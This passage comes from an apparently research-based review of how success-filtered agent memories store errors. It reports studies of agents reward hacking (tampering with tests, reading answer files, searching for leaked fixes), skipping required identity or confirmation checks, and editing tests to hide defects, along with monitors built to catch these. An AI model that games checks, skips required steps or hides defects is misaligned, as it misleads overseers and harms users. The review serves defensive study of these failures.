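The retrieval factor matters if the system retrieves high-scoring entries more often. If the probability of retrieving an entry is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T favors high scores more strongly, A_ret can be as large as e^(b/T). For example, suppose a memory holds 30 wrong entries and 70 correct ones, and T = 0.5. With accurate scores (0 for wrong entries and 1 for correct ones), wrong entries would make up about 5.5% of retrievals. If every wrong entry also scored 1, they would make up 30%, about 5.5 times as much.

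The trust factor applies even if the system retrieves entries purely by similarity. If the agent can see the scores and relies more on entries with higher scores, then A_tr = τ(b)/τ(0) > 1. The theorem follows fairly directly from its assumptions, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured experimentally. The contrast is even sharper in a library that admits only apparent successes, because it would exclude an honestly graded failure.

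Asadolahi and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 1,534 development-set questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved four similar past attempts along with the grades it had given them. It got 61% of questions wrong when all four attempts were wrong answers it had marked as correct, compared with 32% when none were.

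This suggests a feedback loop in which wrong entries cause new errors, some of which also enter the memory. The paper models the loop by letting the agent's error rate rise with the share of wrong entries among those it trusts. On BIRD, the agent marked 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right answers as correct. If the error rate is fixed at 32%, the Bayes formula predicts that 28% of trusted entries will be wrong. Including feedback raises the prediction to 45%. The observed share was 42%.

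The match is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, and putting that rate into the Bayes formula gives 43% without any feedback. Good entries may have lowered the error rate to 32%, or the agent may have retrieved good entries more often for easier questions. Wrong entries were associated with errors within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

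The test of a correction method, LUCID, is more convincing. LUCID lowers a stored attempt's score if its query shows signs of being wrong, such as crashing, returning nothing when the question needs an answer, or filtering on a name that isn't in the question. It never uses the correct answer, yet 90% of the entries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries. Self-graded memory raised accuracy on BIRD from 52.4% to 54.0%, and correcting the scores produced a larger gain, to 56.9%. The correction helped in both runs, by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

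### Using a stronger model as the judge

A stronger model could grade the entries instead, but Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this works only if the new grader's errors are independent of the agent's own. The new grader's score V should correlate strongly with the truth U, and its error ν = V − U should correlate only weakly with the original bias b. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption.

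To see why it matters, suppose the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards V. The new bias is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν

Now write the grader's error as ν = βb + η, where η is the part uncorrelated with the original bias. Then

b′ = [1 − α(1 − β)]b + αη

The original bias shrinks by the full fraction α if β = 0, but if β = 1 it doesn't shrink at all and the correction only adds the noise η. By the authors' formula, a small correction can still help whenever β is below 1, although they describe independence as a necessary condition. The correction helps less as the two graders' errors become more alike.

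A stronger grader helped only a little on Claude Haiku 4.5's memory of factual answers. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the truth, and its errors had a correlation of 0.31 with Haiku's bias. Combining three sizes of GPT-5.4 was no better, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A verifier that looked up outside evidence did much better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, and its errors had a correlation of 0.05 with Haiku's bias. Correcting the memory with this verifier raised the correlation between stored scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.81, while correcting it with GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32.

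In the shampoo task, the agent might mistake a conditioner with a misleading name for shampoo, and a stronger model that reads the same name may make the same mistake. Looking up the product's category in the shop's database would probably reveal the error.

Stronger models sometimes judge better, as GPT-6 Sol did on code patches, but not reliably. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges by using their verdicts as rewards to train agents to operate phones. On the easier tasks, agents trained with GPT-5-mini's verdicts generally did better than those trained with GPT-5.2's, and agents trained with rule-based checks did best.

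Giving the judge better evidence can make a large difference even when the judge and the agent are the same model. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 designed its own judges, which received the transcript of each attempt and data from the environment after it. These judges wrongly passed at most ten attempts in any environment, but they were extremely strict. They passed only 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent succeeded on about two-thirds. Such strictness is tolerable when the judge only decides whether the agent should try again, but if the judge decided what to store, the memory would be almost empty. After the researchers calibrated the judges using ten labelled tasks per environment, the judges passed many more successes but also 13% to 53% of failures.

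It therefore makes sense for someone building a memory to look first for evidence that the agent's own reasoning can't distort, such as a database record or a test that runs the code. If only an LLM judge is available, its false acceptance rate on a sample of the current agent's attempts is a better guide than its general ability.

### One label for many steps

Even a perfect judge would give a 30-step attempt only one label. Outcome-based admission uses that label to keep or discard the whole attempt. It doesn't include credit assignment, which is working out how much each step contributed to the result.

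Successful attempts can therefore bring poor steps into the memory. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an attempt in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which the agent succeeded after 34 steps but spent 15 in a row examining the same fridge without changing anything. Other poor steps are harder to notice. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents to manage the limited space in their prompts, describes an agent that waits until it has almost run out of space before condensing its notes. The attempt may still succeed, but an agent that copies the delay could run out of space on a longer task.

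One way to find the steps that mattered is to remove each one and replay the rest. *TrajEvolve* (2026) did this with a successful ALFWorld attempt to put a clean knife on a side table. The first four steps were unsuccessful searches of drawers, and the task still succeeded without them. Removing any of the other six made it fail. But a step that turns out to be unnecessary isn't always a mistake. The agent didn't know where the knife was, and a stored routine without the searches would work only if the next knife were in the same place.

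Failed attempts can contain good steps too. *PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AppWorld task in which an agent had to deny all pending requests from certain contacts. A successful attempt and a failed one both began by reading the documentation for the contacts interface. The successful attempt then collected all 14 matching requests before denying them. The failed attempt denied requests while still paging through the list and missed one, probably because each denial changed what was on the later pages. An outcome-based rule would discard the whole failed attempt, including the sensible first step and the 13 correct denials.

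In one ALFWorld case, an agent reasonably opened a closed cabinet to look for a cup, but later cooled a mug instead. Yang and colleagues say such cases "expose a failure of outcome-only memory" because the same action can occur in failures and also contribute to successes.

PEARL changes a model's weights during training and doesn't store examples for later use. It compares two continuations from the same point in an attempt, one of which ended better, and finds where they first differ. It then groups similar decisions from many pairs. If a kind of decision recurs in the worse continuations and doesn't match a pattern from the better ones, training penalises it more heavily. Because of the comparison with the better continuations, training didn't add penalties for reading the documentation or opening the cabinet. In a single training run on AppWorld, adding this comparison raised the success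 rate by 5.2 points on normal tasks and 3.0 points on harder ones.

The choice of steps mattered as well. PEARL reached 57.7% on the normal tasks, compared with 49.2% when the researchers applied the same amount of extra penalty at random places in the same failed attempts. Yang and colleagues note that the decisions PEARL selects are not proven errors, but the comparison shows that attempts contain useful information about individual steps that a single label for the whole attempt leaves out.

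An outcome-based library loses the good steps in a failed attempt. This matters little if other attempts at the task succeed, because those will often contain the same steps, but it matters much more when every attempt fails, because the library then stores nothing. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one household task. A model that estimated whether each step had made progress could still rate some steps above others. Across all such groups of failures early in training, nearly all the highest-rated steps involved going somewhere new, or opening or handling an object.

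Failed attempts sometimes contain all the evidence the agent needed. *VimRAG* (2026), which studies agents that search large collections of images and documents, removed the redundant steps from failed attempts and reran the evaluation on what was left. Performance recovered, because the agents had found the right evidence but had buried it among irrelevant searches. An outcome-based rule would have discarded the evidence along with those searches.

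## Shortcuts that satisfy the check and are then reused

An agent can pass a success check by using a shortcut, a method that passes without doing the intended task. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. For example, the web-shop agent that answers with every date in the order history passes the check, but the customer still doesn't know when they last bought shampoo.

Outcome-based admission would store this method, and the method would keep working. Listing every date passes the check for products like toothpaste or batteries too, because the trick depends on the check, not the product. Shortcuts are also often shorter than real solutions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a bug that lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which allows a solution in far fewer moves. A memory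 system that selects efficient attempts might well keep the solution that exploits the bug over the legitimate one.

Not every attempted shortcut passes, however. Let h be the share of attempts that try a certain shortcut, s_h the share of those attempts that pass the check, and s the share of all attempts that pass. If a library stores every attempt that passes, the share of its entries that contain the shortcut is

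h × s_h / s

A shortcut is therefore more common in the library than in the agent's ordinary behaviour if attempts that use it pass more often than average, and less common if they pass less often. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reviewed one model's attempts at programming tasks from real software projects. The success check was a set of software tests, and 60.0% of all attempts passed. The last column below applies the formula to the team's figures.

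| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | Share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.9% |
| Tampering with the program that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |

A success filter would slightly favour copied solutions and remove some of the tampering. Agents may tamper mainly when honest work has failed, which would lower the pass rate of tampered attempts. The team had also closed several known leaks before collecting these attempts, so tampering might succeed more often in a less carefully built environment.

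### How often agents take shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents small machine-learning projects that each contained a tempting shortcut. In one project, the agent had to predict a number for each row of a table. A row had 50 features and an identifier for its source, such as a particular user. The number followed this formula:

y = β·x + b_e + noise

Here x is the list of features, and β·x is the part of the answer that an agent can learn from them. The offset b_e depends on the source e and not on the features, so an agent can estimate it only by averaging the known values for that source. This works very well on the public test set, which has the same sources as the training data, but doesn't help on a hidden test set where every source is new.

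Each agent repeatedly edited a program and ran it on the public test until time ran out. Outcome-based admission applied here to versions of the program, because each agent was instructed to keep a change if the public score improved and undo it otherwise.

Two LLM judges then assessed whether each final program relied on a shortcut. Averaged over both judges, 57.1% of runs did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs, and in the others its rate was 46.8%. Across all models, the rate was 82.5% on the project described above and 72.5% on a second one, where the test set contained near-copies of training rows. It was 16.3% on a third, where the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn.

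These rates depend partly on what counts as a shortcut. The standard instructions didn't mention that the hidden test would have new sources, and a company that wants predictions about its existing customers would be right to use those customers' past values. But in half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on overlapping sources, duplicates and similar leaks, and the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the rule than without it.

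Six of the seven agents seemed to recognise that they were taking shortcuts. A further LLM judge found that each of the six had named the shortcut or questioned its method in at least 88% of the runs in which it used one. DeepSeek presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its shortcut runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1%, compared with 43.2% and 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A memory that extracts lessons from the agent's own reasoning might therefore keep Claude's doubts as a warning but record DeepSeek's account as advice.

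Coding agents also look for existing answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Gui had blocked the network and removed later versions of the code from each project's history, but on 18 of the 20 tasks at least one model still tried to find the fix instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history, then the data underlying that history, and finally the rest of the disk. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, flagged only on a task about a broken build, where inspecting the installed software is normal work.

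More models tended to try shortcuts on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their games and models, so shortcuts are likely to be most common on the tasks where a good memory would help an agent most.

Gui counted attempts to find an answer in a sealed environment designed to make them fail. One model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and might have left the fix behind. It searched in several places, found nothing and went back to the user's request. If a run like this ended in a correct fix, a memory that keeps whole trajectories would store the search along with the fix. A later agent might then repeat the search in a less tightly sealed environment, where it could succeed.

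### When an agent remembers an earlier shortcut

Roth and colleagues built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games containing shortcuts that a program can detect. To study memory, they used Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The agent could also browse files, one of which contained the answer, and reading that file counted as a hack. Each run consisted of ten games, and the agent kept its full memory of the earlier ones.

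GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these runs. They often needed several games to discover the file, but Roth and colleagues report that once a model hacks, it "almost certainly hacks again". Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the shortcut in this setting.

The models seem to have discovered the shortcut and then reused it. A high repeat rate alone doesn't prove this, because an agent that remembered nothing would also follow every first hack with another if it always looked for the file in half the runs and never looked in the other half. But these models often first read the file in a later game, whereas an agent that always looked would read it in the first. In one run, Gemini also mentioned in its reasoning the file it had used in the previous game and proposed checking whether the same approach would work again.

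A separate experiment varied how hard the file was to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt stated its location, but never read it when they had to find it themselves, even if it was in the folder where they started. A memory entry that recorded the location would give a later agent the same information and could have a similar effect. The comparison isn't exact, because a model may assume that it is allowed to read a file its instructions mention.

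The ten-game runs had no admission rule, so the agent remembered its losses as well as its wins. The runs show that an agent will reuse a shortcut it remembers, but they don't test whether a success filter would have admitted the shortcut. It probably would have, because reading the answer file reliably raised the win rate. By the formula above, a memory that kept only wins would contain a larger share of games with the shortcut than one that kept every game.

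### Memories in which the wrong action scored best

A customer-service agent's success check may be the customer's rating. The shortcut is then any action that earns a high rating, whether or not it is the right thing to do. Shao and colleagues tested whether a record of such ratings could change an agent's behaviour.

They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a new request with a memory in the format of AgentNet, a system in which agents store past successes and failures. The memory listed how often each available action had succeeded and described six past interactions, three successful and three failed. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

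Without a memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response, meaning one that harms the user or the business the agent works for. With the memory, the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. Every model exceeded 60%, with GPT-5 the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy. The memory recorded a 99.5% success rate for refunds and only 2% for explaining policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order without being asked, citing an earlier customer who had asked about returns, received an unexpected refund and left a score of 99.

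In the medical case, a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest. The memory listed a 99% success rate for reassurance and a 1% success rate for sending people to the emergency room, because users whose symptoms turned out to be harmless had been furious about the wasted visit. Gemini told the user to rest, drink water and breathe deeply. Shao and colleagues point out that ratings like these could also arise from missing data, since patients seriously harmed by bad advice may never leave a score.

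Claude Sonnet 4 handled a similar request correctly. It told the user to call emergency services and reasoned that the low scores seemed to come from less serious cases.

The prompt set the same target with and without the memory, so the target alone didn't cause the unsafe answers. However, Shao and colleagues asked the LLM judge whether *memory* had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, which weakens the comparison because a "no" is more likely when there is no memory. They also used a human judge, which reduces this concern.

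A larger limitation is that the researchers wrote the histories themselves and made the success rates extremely lopsided. The experiment is good evidence that many models will follow such a memory, but it doesn't show how often one would develop in practice. The memories also included failures, so the agent could see that the honest alternatives had scored badly. A library that stored only successes would leave out those failures, and the refunds alone might be less persuasive.

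In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let the agent build up its history through simulated conversations instead of hand-written entries. One language model played the customers, another, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, played the service agent, and an evaluator rated each reply. The score and comments then went into the agent's memory. They ran this for 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

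Here an agent found a shortcut and reused it from its own memory. But the evidence comes from one model in one setting, and the memory also kept low-rated rounds, so no success filter selected the refund. A success filter would have admitted the refund if its rating was above the threshold.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the experiment with 40 cases and 11 newer models. They also tried adding a safety reminder to the prompt. These are the average unsafe rates across the models, calculated from their results:

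| Domain | No memory | With memory | With memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| Customer service | 0.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
| All four | 12.5% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

Memory again made unsafe answers much more common, especially in customer service. In sales, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 already gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so memory strengthened an existing tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any domain, with or without memory. GPT-5.2 with memory gave unsafe answers in every customer-service case but in none of the finance cases.

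The reminder helped some models a great deal in sales but had little effect in customer service. Shao and colleagues had a similar result when they told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, as the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

These results make it unlikely that the original finding was specific to the older models. They aren't fully independent, because several researchers worked on both papers. Each domain also has about ten cases, so a single answer can change a model's rate by about ten points. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that fills its memory with successful trajectories, but they designed the 40 histories themselves. As in the original experiment, no success check determined what went into the memory.

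### When passing the check is all that counts

A complete test would need an agent that finds a shortcut on its own, a success check that decides what to store, and a later attempt that retrieves the stored entry. None of these memory experiments had all three. The Wordle game could provide such a test if researchers stored only the games the agent won and started each new game with no memory except what the library returns. They could then compare the results with those of a second library that leaves out wins obtained from the answer file.

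The closest evidence on what a success filter does comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes many attempts at a task and training makes the choices in the rewarded attempts more likely. The Qwen Team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model with a reward for passing software tests. As with outcome-based admission, the reward did not depend on how the agent passed, but training changed the model's weights instead of adding to an external memory.

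During this training, the pass rate could rise even as a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the trained model passed the tests in 68.8% of attempts. In 28.6% of all attempts, it passed using a shortcut that the team's monitor detected. If a library had stored every success from this model, about 42% of its entries would have contained a detected shortcut. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, the figure would have been 53%.

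The team also trained the model with the monitor switched on. The monitor examined the commands, files and network requests in each attempt, and the team penalised attempts that matched a known shortcut. Because a stronger agent may find new shortcuts, a reviewing agent inspected recent attempts after each training stage and added any recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

With monitoring, passes that used a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and passes with no detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Some of this improvement may be illusory, since the model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor missed. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a designer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts.

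## Rule violations behind a correct result

An agent can do the intended task and reach the right result but still break a rule on the way. This is a rule-breaking success, or what some papers call a "corrupt success". The success label is accurate, so a better judge of the result would not catch the violation. The best-studied cases are in customer service, because companies give agents written rules about what to check and confirm before acting.

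### What tau-bench checks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent receives a policy document and tools that read or change the company's database. Advani studied conversations from tau2-bench, a later version.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and asks how much each option would save. The score is

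r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored correct one, which in this task means the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The term r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this task the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. If either term is 0, the attempt fails.

Looking up a customer's profile and asking the customer for confirmation don't change the database, so an agent that skips both steps can leave the same final database as one that takes them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires.

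The score does catch many other violations. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database, so an agent that makes a forbidden change will normally fail. The tools also enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The violations the score misses are those that don't affect the final database, such as skipping a check that the customer would have passed.

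### How many successes contain violations

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to count these cases. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, records what the agent observed and did at every step. It divides the agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user. It also separates what the agent observes into the policy and tool descriptions, the results of tool calls, and the dialogue. Four tests compare these records with each other:

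- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions followed the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent said about the policy was true.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent's claims about its actions matched its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** the facts and figures it gave the user matched the tool results.

Each test gives 1 or 0 for the whole conversation, so one breach is enough for a 0. Two further tests ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. The gated score multiplies all six by the benchmark's own score U:

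U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

Cao and colleagues also tested for a rude tone, references to the wrong account and exposure of personal data, but left these checks out of the gate because no model failed them.

They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 was the judge and could see the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript. The last column below is calculated from their success rates.

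| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with gates | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A developer choosing a model for the shop by success rate would pick Mistral over Kimi. If the developer then stored every success, about three-quarters of the entries would come from conversations with a violation. Consistency also fell sharply when violations counted as failures. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but only 24% when all four also had to be free of violations.

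GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of its competitors, which could have biased the results in its favour. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of the flags. This is good evidence that the flags were mostly right, but it can't reveal violations that the judge missed.

Many of the violations were things the agent said, such as a wrong baggage allowance or an invented departure time. Only 50 of the 131 flagged conversations involved a policy compliance violation. These violations occurred in about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and nearly 30% of Mistral's. The category includes missed checks, forbidden actions, unauthorised offers and unnecessary transfers to human staff. If a memory stores a workflow as actions only, it would probably leave out a false statement but keep a forbidden action.

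In one conversation, a customer changed to a cheaper flight and asked Kimi to put the refund on a travel certificate, an option Kimi had offered. The tool rejected the certificate, so Kimi sent the $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark's correct answer also used the gift card, so the attempt earned full marks. Kimi did the same with a $414 refund in another conversation. An extraction module might well record the switch to the gift card as a useful way to recover from an error.

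Mistral told another customer that an upgrade would cost $69, then charged $209 after the customer agreed. This attempt also earned full marks, because the customer was supposed to get the upgrade and the final booking in the database was correct.

Some of the perfect scores were accidents of the benchmark. Mistral once promised to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act, so the database stayed unchanged, as the task required.

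### Which violations matter

The gates treat every violation as equally serious, so the 27% to 78% range is a poor guide to how much harm the stored entries would do. This problem is greater in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and to predict the steps each task needs. Other calls to the model then compare the agent's attempt with both.

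Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 attempts by three models at tau2-bench tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on 58 attempts, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one rule violation.

Most of these violations were probably trivial. The agent's instructions say not to write to the user and call a tool in the same message, and Claude did this 449 times, in 128 of its 140 attempts. This habit hardly matters to a customer, and passing it on through a library would do little damage. AgentPex also flagged seven subjective remarks, including one telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

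Other violations were more serious. In 11 cases, Claude did arithmetic itself when the rules required a calculator tool. In Sharma and colleagues' example, it correctly added $248 and $259, but an agent that copies the habit may eventually quote a wrong total. Claude also failed 30 times to recheck the database after changing it, which could leave a failed cancellation unnoticed. However, in the case that the paper describes in detail, this requirement came from the plan that AgentPex had predicted, so an agent can violate a step that the company never wrote down.

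The most serious violation was o4-mini changing a customer's account without the required identity check, which it did seven times. These counts cover all of a model's attempts, including failures, so they don't show how many such cases would enter a library of successes. A low number of violations can also be misleading. o4-mini scored higher than Claude on following the required order of steps (80.6 versus 59.2 out of 100), but it was the only model that skipped authentication.

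*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of flaw, tool calls that the environment couldn't carry out. In one experiment, an agent using Llama 4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan and succeeded on 148 of 200 tasks, but 138 of those successes came after at least one invalid call.

Invalid calls are much easier to deal with than missing checks because they produce errors, so a system can find and delete them before storing the attempt, as some of the systems described earlier do. A missing check produces no error unless the tool itself requires it. If a cancellation tool accepts any ticket, an agent that never asks whether the ticket is refundable can still make a series of calls that runs without errors. Rezaeian and colleagues likewise say that being executable doesn't guarantee that an attempt was safe or did what the user meant.

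### An invented example: the cancelled ticket

Suppose a railway company's policy requires its agent to open a ticket's fare conditions and confirm that the ticket is refundable before cancelling it. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce this rule. It cancels any ticket it receives and refunds the price.

Anna asks to cancel her ticket. The agent finds her booking, cancels the ticket and tells her that a refund is on its way, without ever opening the fare conditions. Her ticket happens to be refundable. The final database is exactly what it would have been if the agent had checked, so the attempt counts as a success, and the system extracts this workflow:

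1. Find the booking with {booking number}.
2. Cancel {ticket}.
3. Tell {customer} that the refund is on its way.

The extraction module has summarised the attempt accurately. It didn't drop the check, because there was no check in the attempt to drop.

Ben then asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. His request is much like Anna's, so the system retrieves the workflow. If the agent follows it, the company refunds a ticket it shouldn't. A benchmark with a stored correct answer would mark this attempt as a failure, so the system would add nothing to the library, but the workflow from Anna's case would stay there. If the system instead judged success by Ben's satisfaction rating, the attempt would probably pass, and the system would store a second example of cancelling without the check.

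How well a success filter removes such attempts depends on the customers. Suppose that half of all attempts skip the check, that 90% of customers hold refundable tickets, and that agents which do check always reach the right result. Attempts without the check then pass 90% of the time, and 95% of all attempts pass. By the formula used earlier for shortcuts, the share of stored entries without the check is

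0.5 × 0.9 / 0.95 = 47%

The filter reduces the share of unchecked attempts only from 50% to 47%. If just 20% of customers held refundable tickets, the share would fall to 17%. So the filter removes the fewest unchecked attempts when most requests are legitimate, which is probably normal for a company.

### From a stored entry to a repeated violation

No published experiment appears to test the whole sequence, in which an attempt breaks a rule but succeeds, passes a success filter, is stored, and leads to a repeat of the violation. Cao et al. and Sharma et al. both found violations in many attempts that passed, but neither built a memory from those attempts.

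*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the later steps. In one experiment, an agent carried out small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions. In one such note, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation" and added "Just proceed."

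In a new session, the agent then had the note loaded and was given a far more serious task, such as a payment run or a change to someone's benefits. Something in the environment gave the agent a reason to ask the user before acting. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking.

Another experiment tested a stored procedure, which is closer to what a skill library holds. An agent spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests. In each session the program was correct and locked against editing, so updating the test was the right repair. The agent's notes often recorded this as a general routine. Liang and colleagues then gave the agent 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked program had a broken safeguard, so it should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. They measured how often the agent instead changed the test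 so that it no longer detected the defect.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, with note | Defects hidden, no memory | Defects hidden, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 54% | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

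(The unsafe-action figures are averages of the everyday and coding scenarios. Fable 5's safety classifier ended 39% of its sessions with notes in the test experiment, which lowers its last figure. Without those sessions it would be about 9%.)

In one of the 50 cases, a faulty permission check gave an unknown type of user administrator rights. Across the five models, agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts, while agents without memory hid it in none of 15. Most of the altered tests required the program to let users of an unknown type delete, so correcting the fault later would have made those tests fail.

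Writing the note often made unsafe actions more common. Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions was 80% when it received its own note about the chore and 33% when it received the full transcript instead. A model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the original instructions. But narrower wording may not be enough, as even the notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time.

These results make the ticket example plausible, but they differ from it in important ways. Neither memory came from a success that broke a rule, because the user had permitted the agent to skip confirmation and the test repairs were correct. The system also loaded the notes automatically and had no success filter. Finally, a note not to ask is a direct instruction, while the ticket workflow only omits a check. The agent might be more likely to add a missing step than to disobey an instruction.

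In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case with no such instruction. An agent worked through ten requests in a row, for example to delete old files. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so the agent was not supposed to delete it. The third file was ordinary in one version of the queue, while in the other the legal department had lifted an earlier hold on it, so deleting it was correct.

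That single difference made violations more common in all 13 small open-weight models they tested. In the worst-affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%, but in two others it fell by about one percentage point or less. When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the agent skipping the third file, the agent became more likely to skip the seventh as well. This suggests the agents were copying their earlier decision instead of checking the new file's status.

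Anna and Ben's tickets differ in the same way as the two files, and the agent's earlier decision on Anna's ticket could mislead it about Ben's. But Tian and colleagues' agents saw the earlier decision within the same session, and the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor. The experiment doesn't show that a large model would be misled by a workflow retrieved days later.

### Whether a written policy overrides the memory

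One could reply that the workflow is only advice, since the railway's policy is still in the agent's prompt when Ben writes in and still requires the agent to open the fare conditions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a policy in tau-bench is authoritative by construction, so departing from it is an error whatever else the agent has read.

A designer can also state which source takes priority. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the prompt for a retail agent includes the shop's full policy and an instruction to use an insight from a past run only after checking that the evidence behind it fits both the current request and the policy.

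This is a sensible precaution, but every agent that Cao and colleagues tested also had the policy in its prompt, and violations still happened without any memory that encouraged them. The policy therefore can't be relied on to prevent further violations, especially when the agent also has an example of the task going well without the check.

The prompt for Liang and colleagues' high-stakes tasks also told agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to "check with the user when warranted". Sonnet 4.6 still acted without asking in 80% of cases when it had a note. This instruction leaves the agent to decide when a check is warranted, and agents might more reliably follow a rule that names a specific check.

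Tian and colleagues tested a more specific rule on tau2-bench's telecoms tasks. They told the agent not to lift a phone line's suspension if the customer's contract had ended. All four models they tested broke this rule more often just after correctly lifting a similar suspension than after making an unrelated change.

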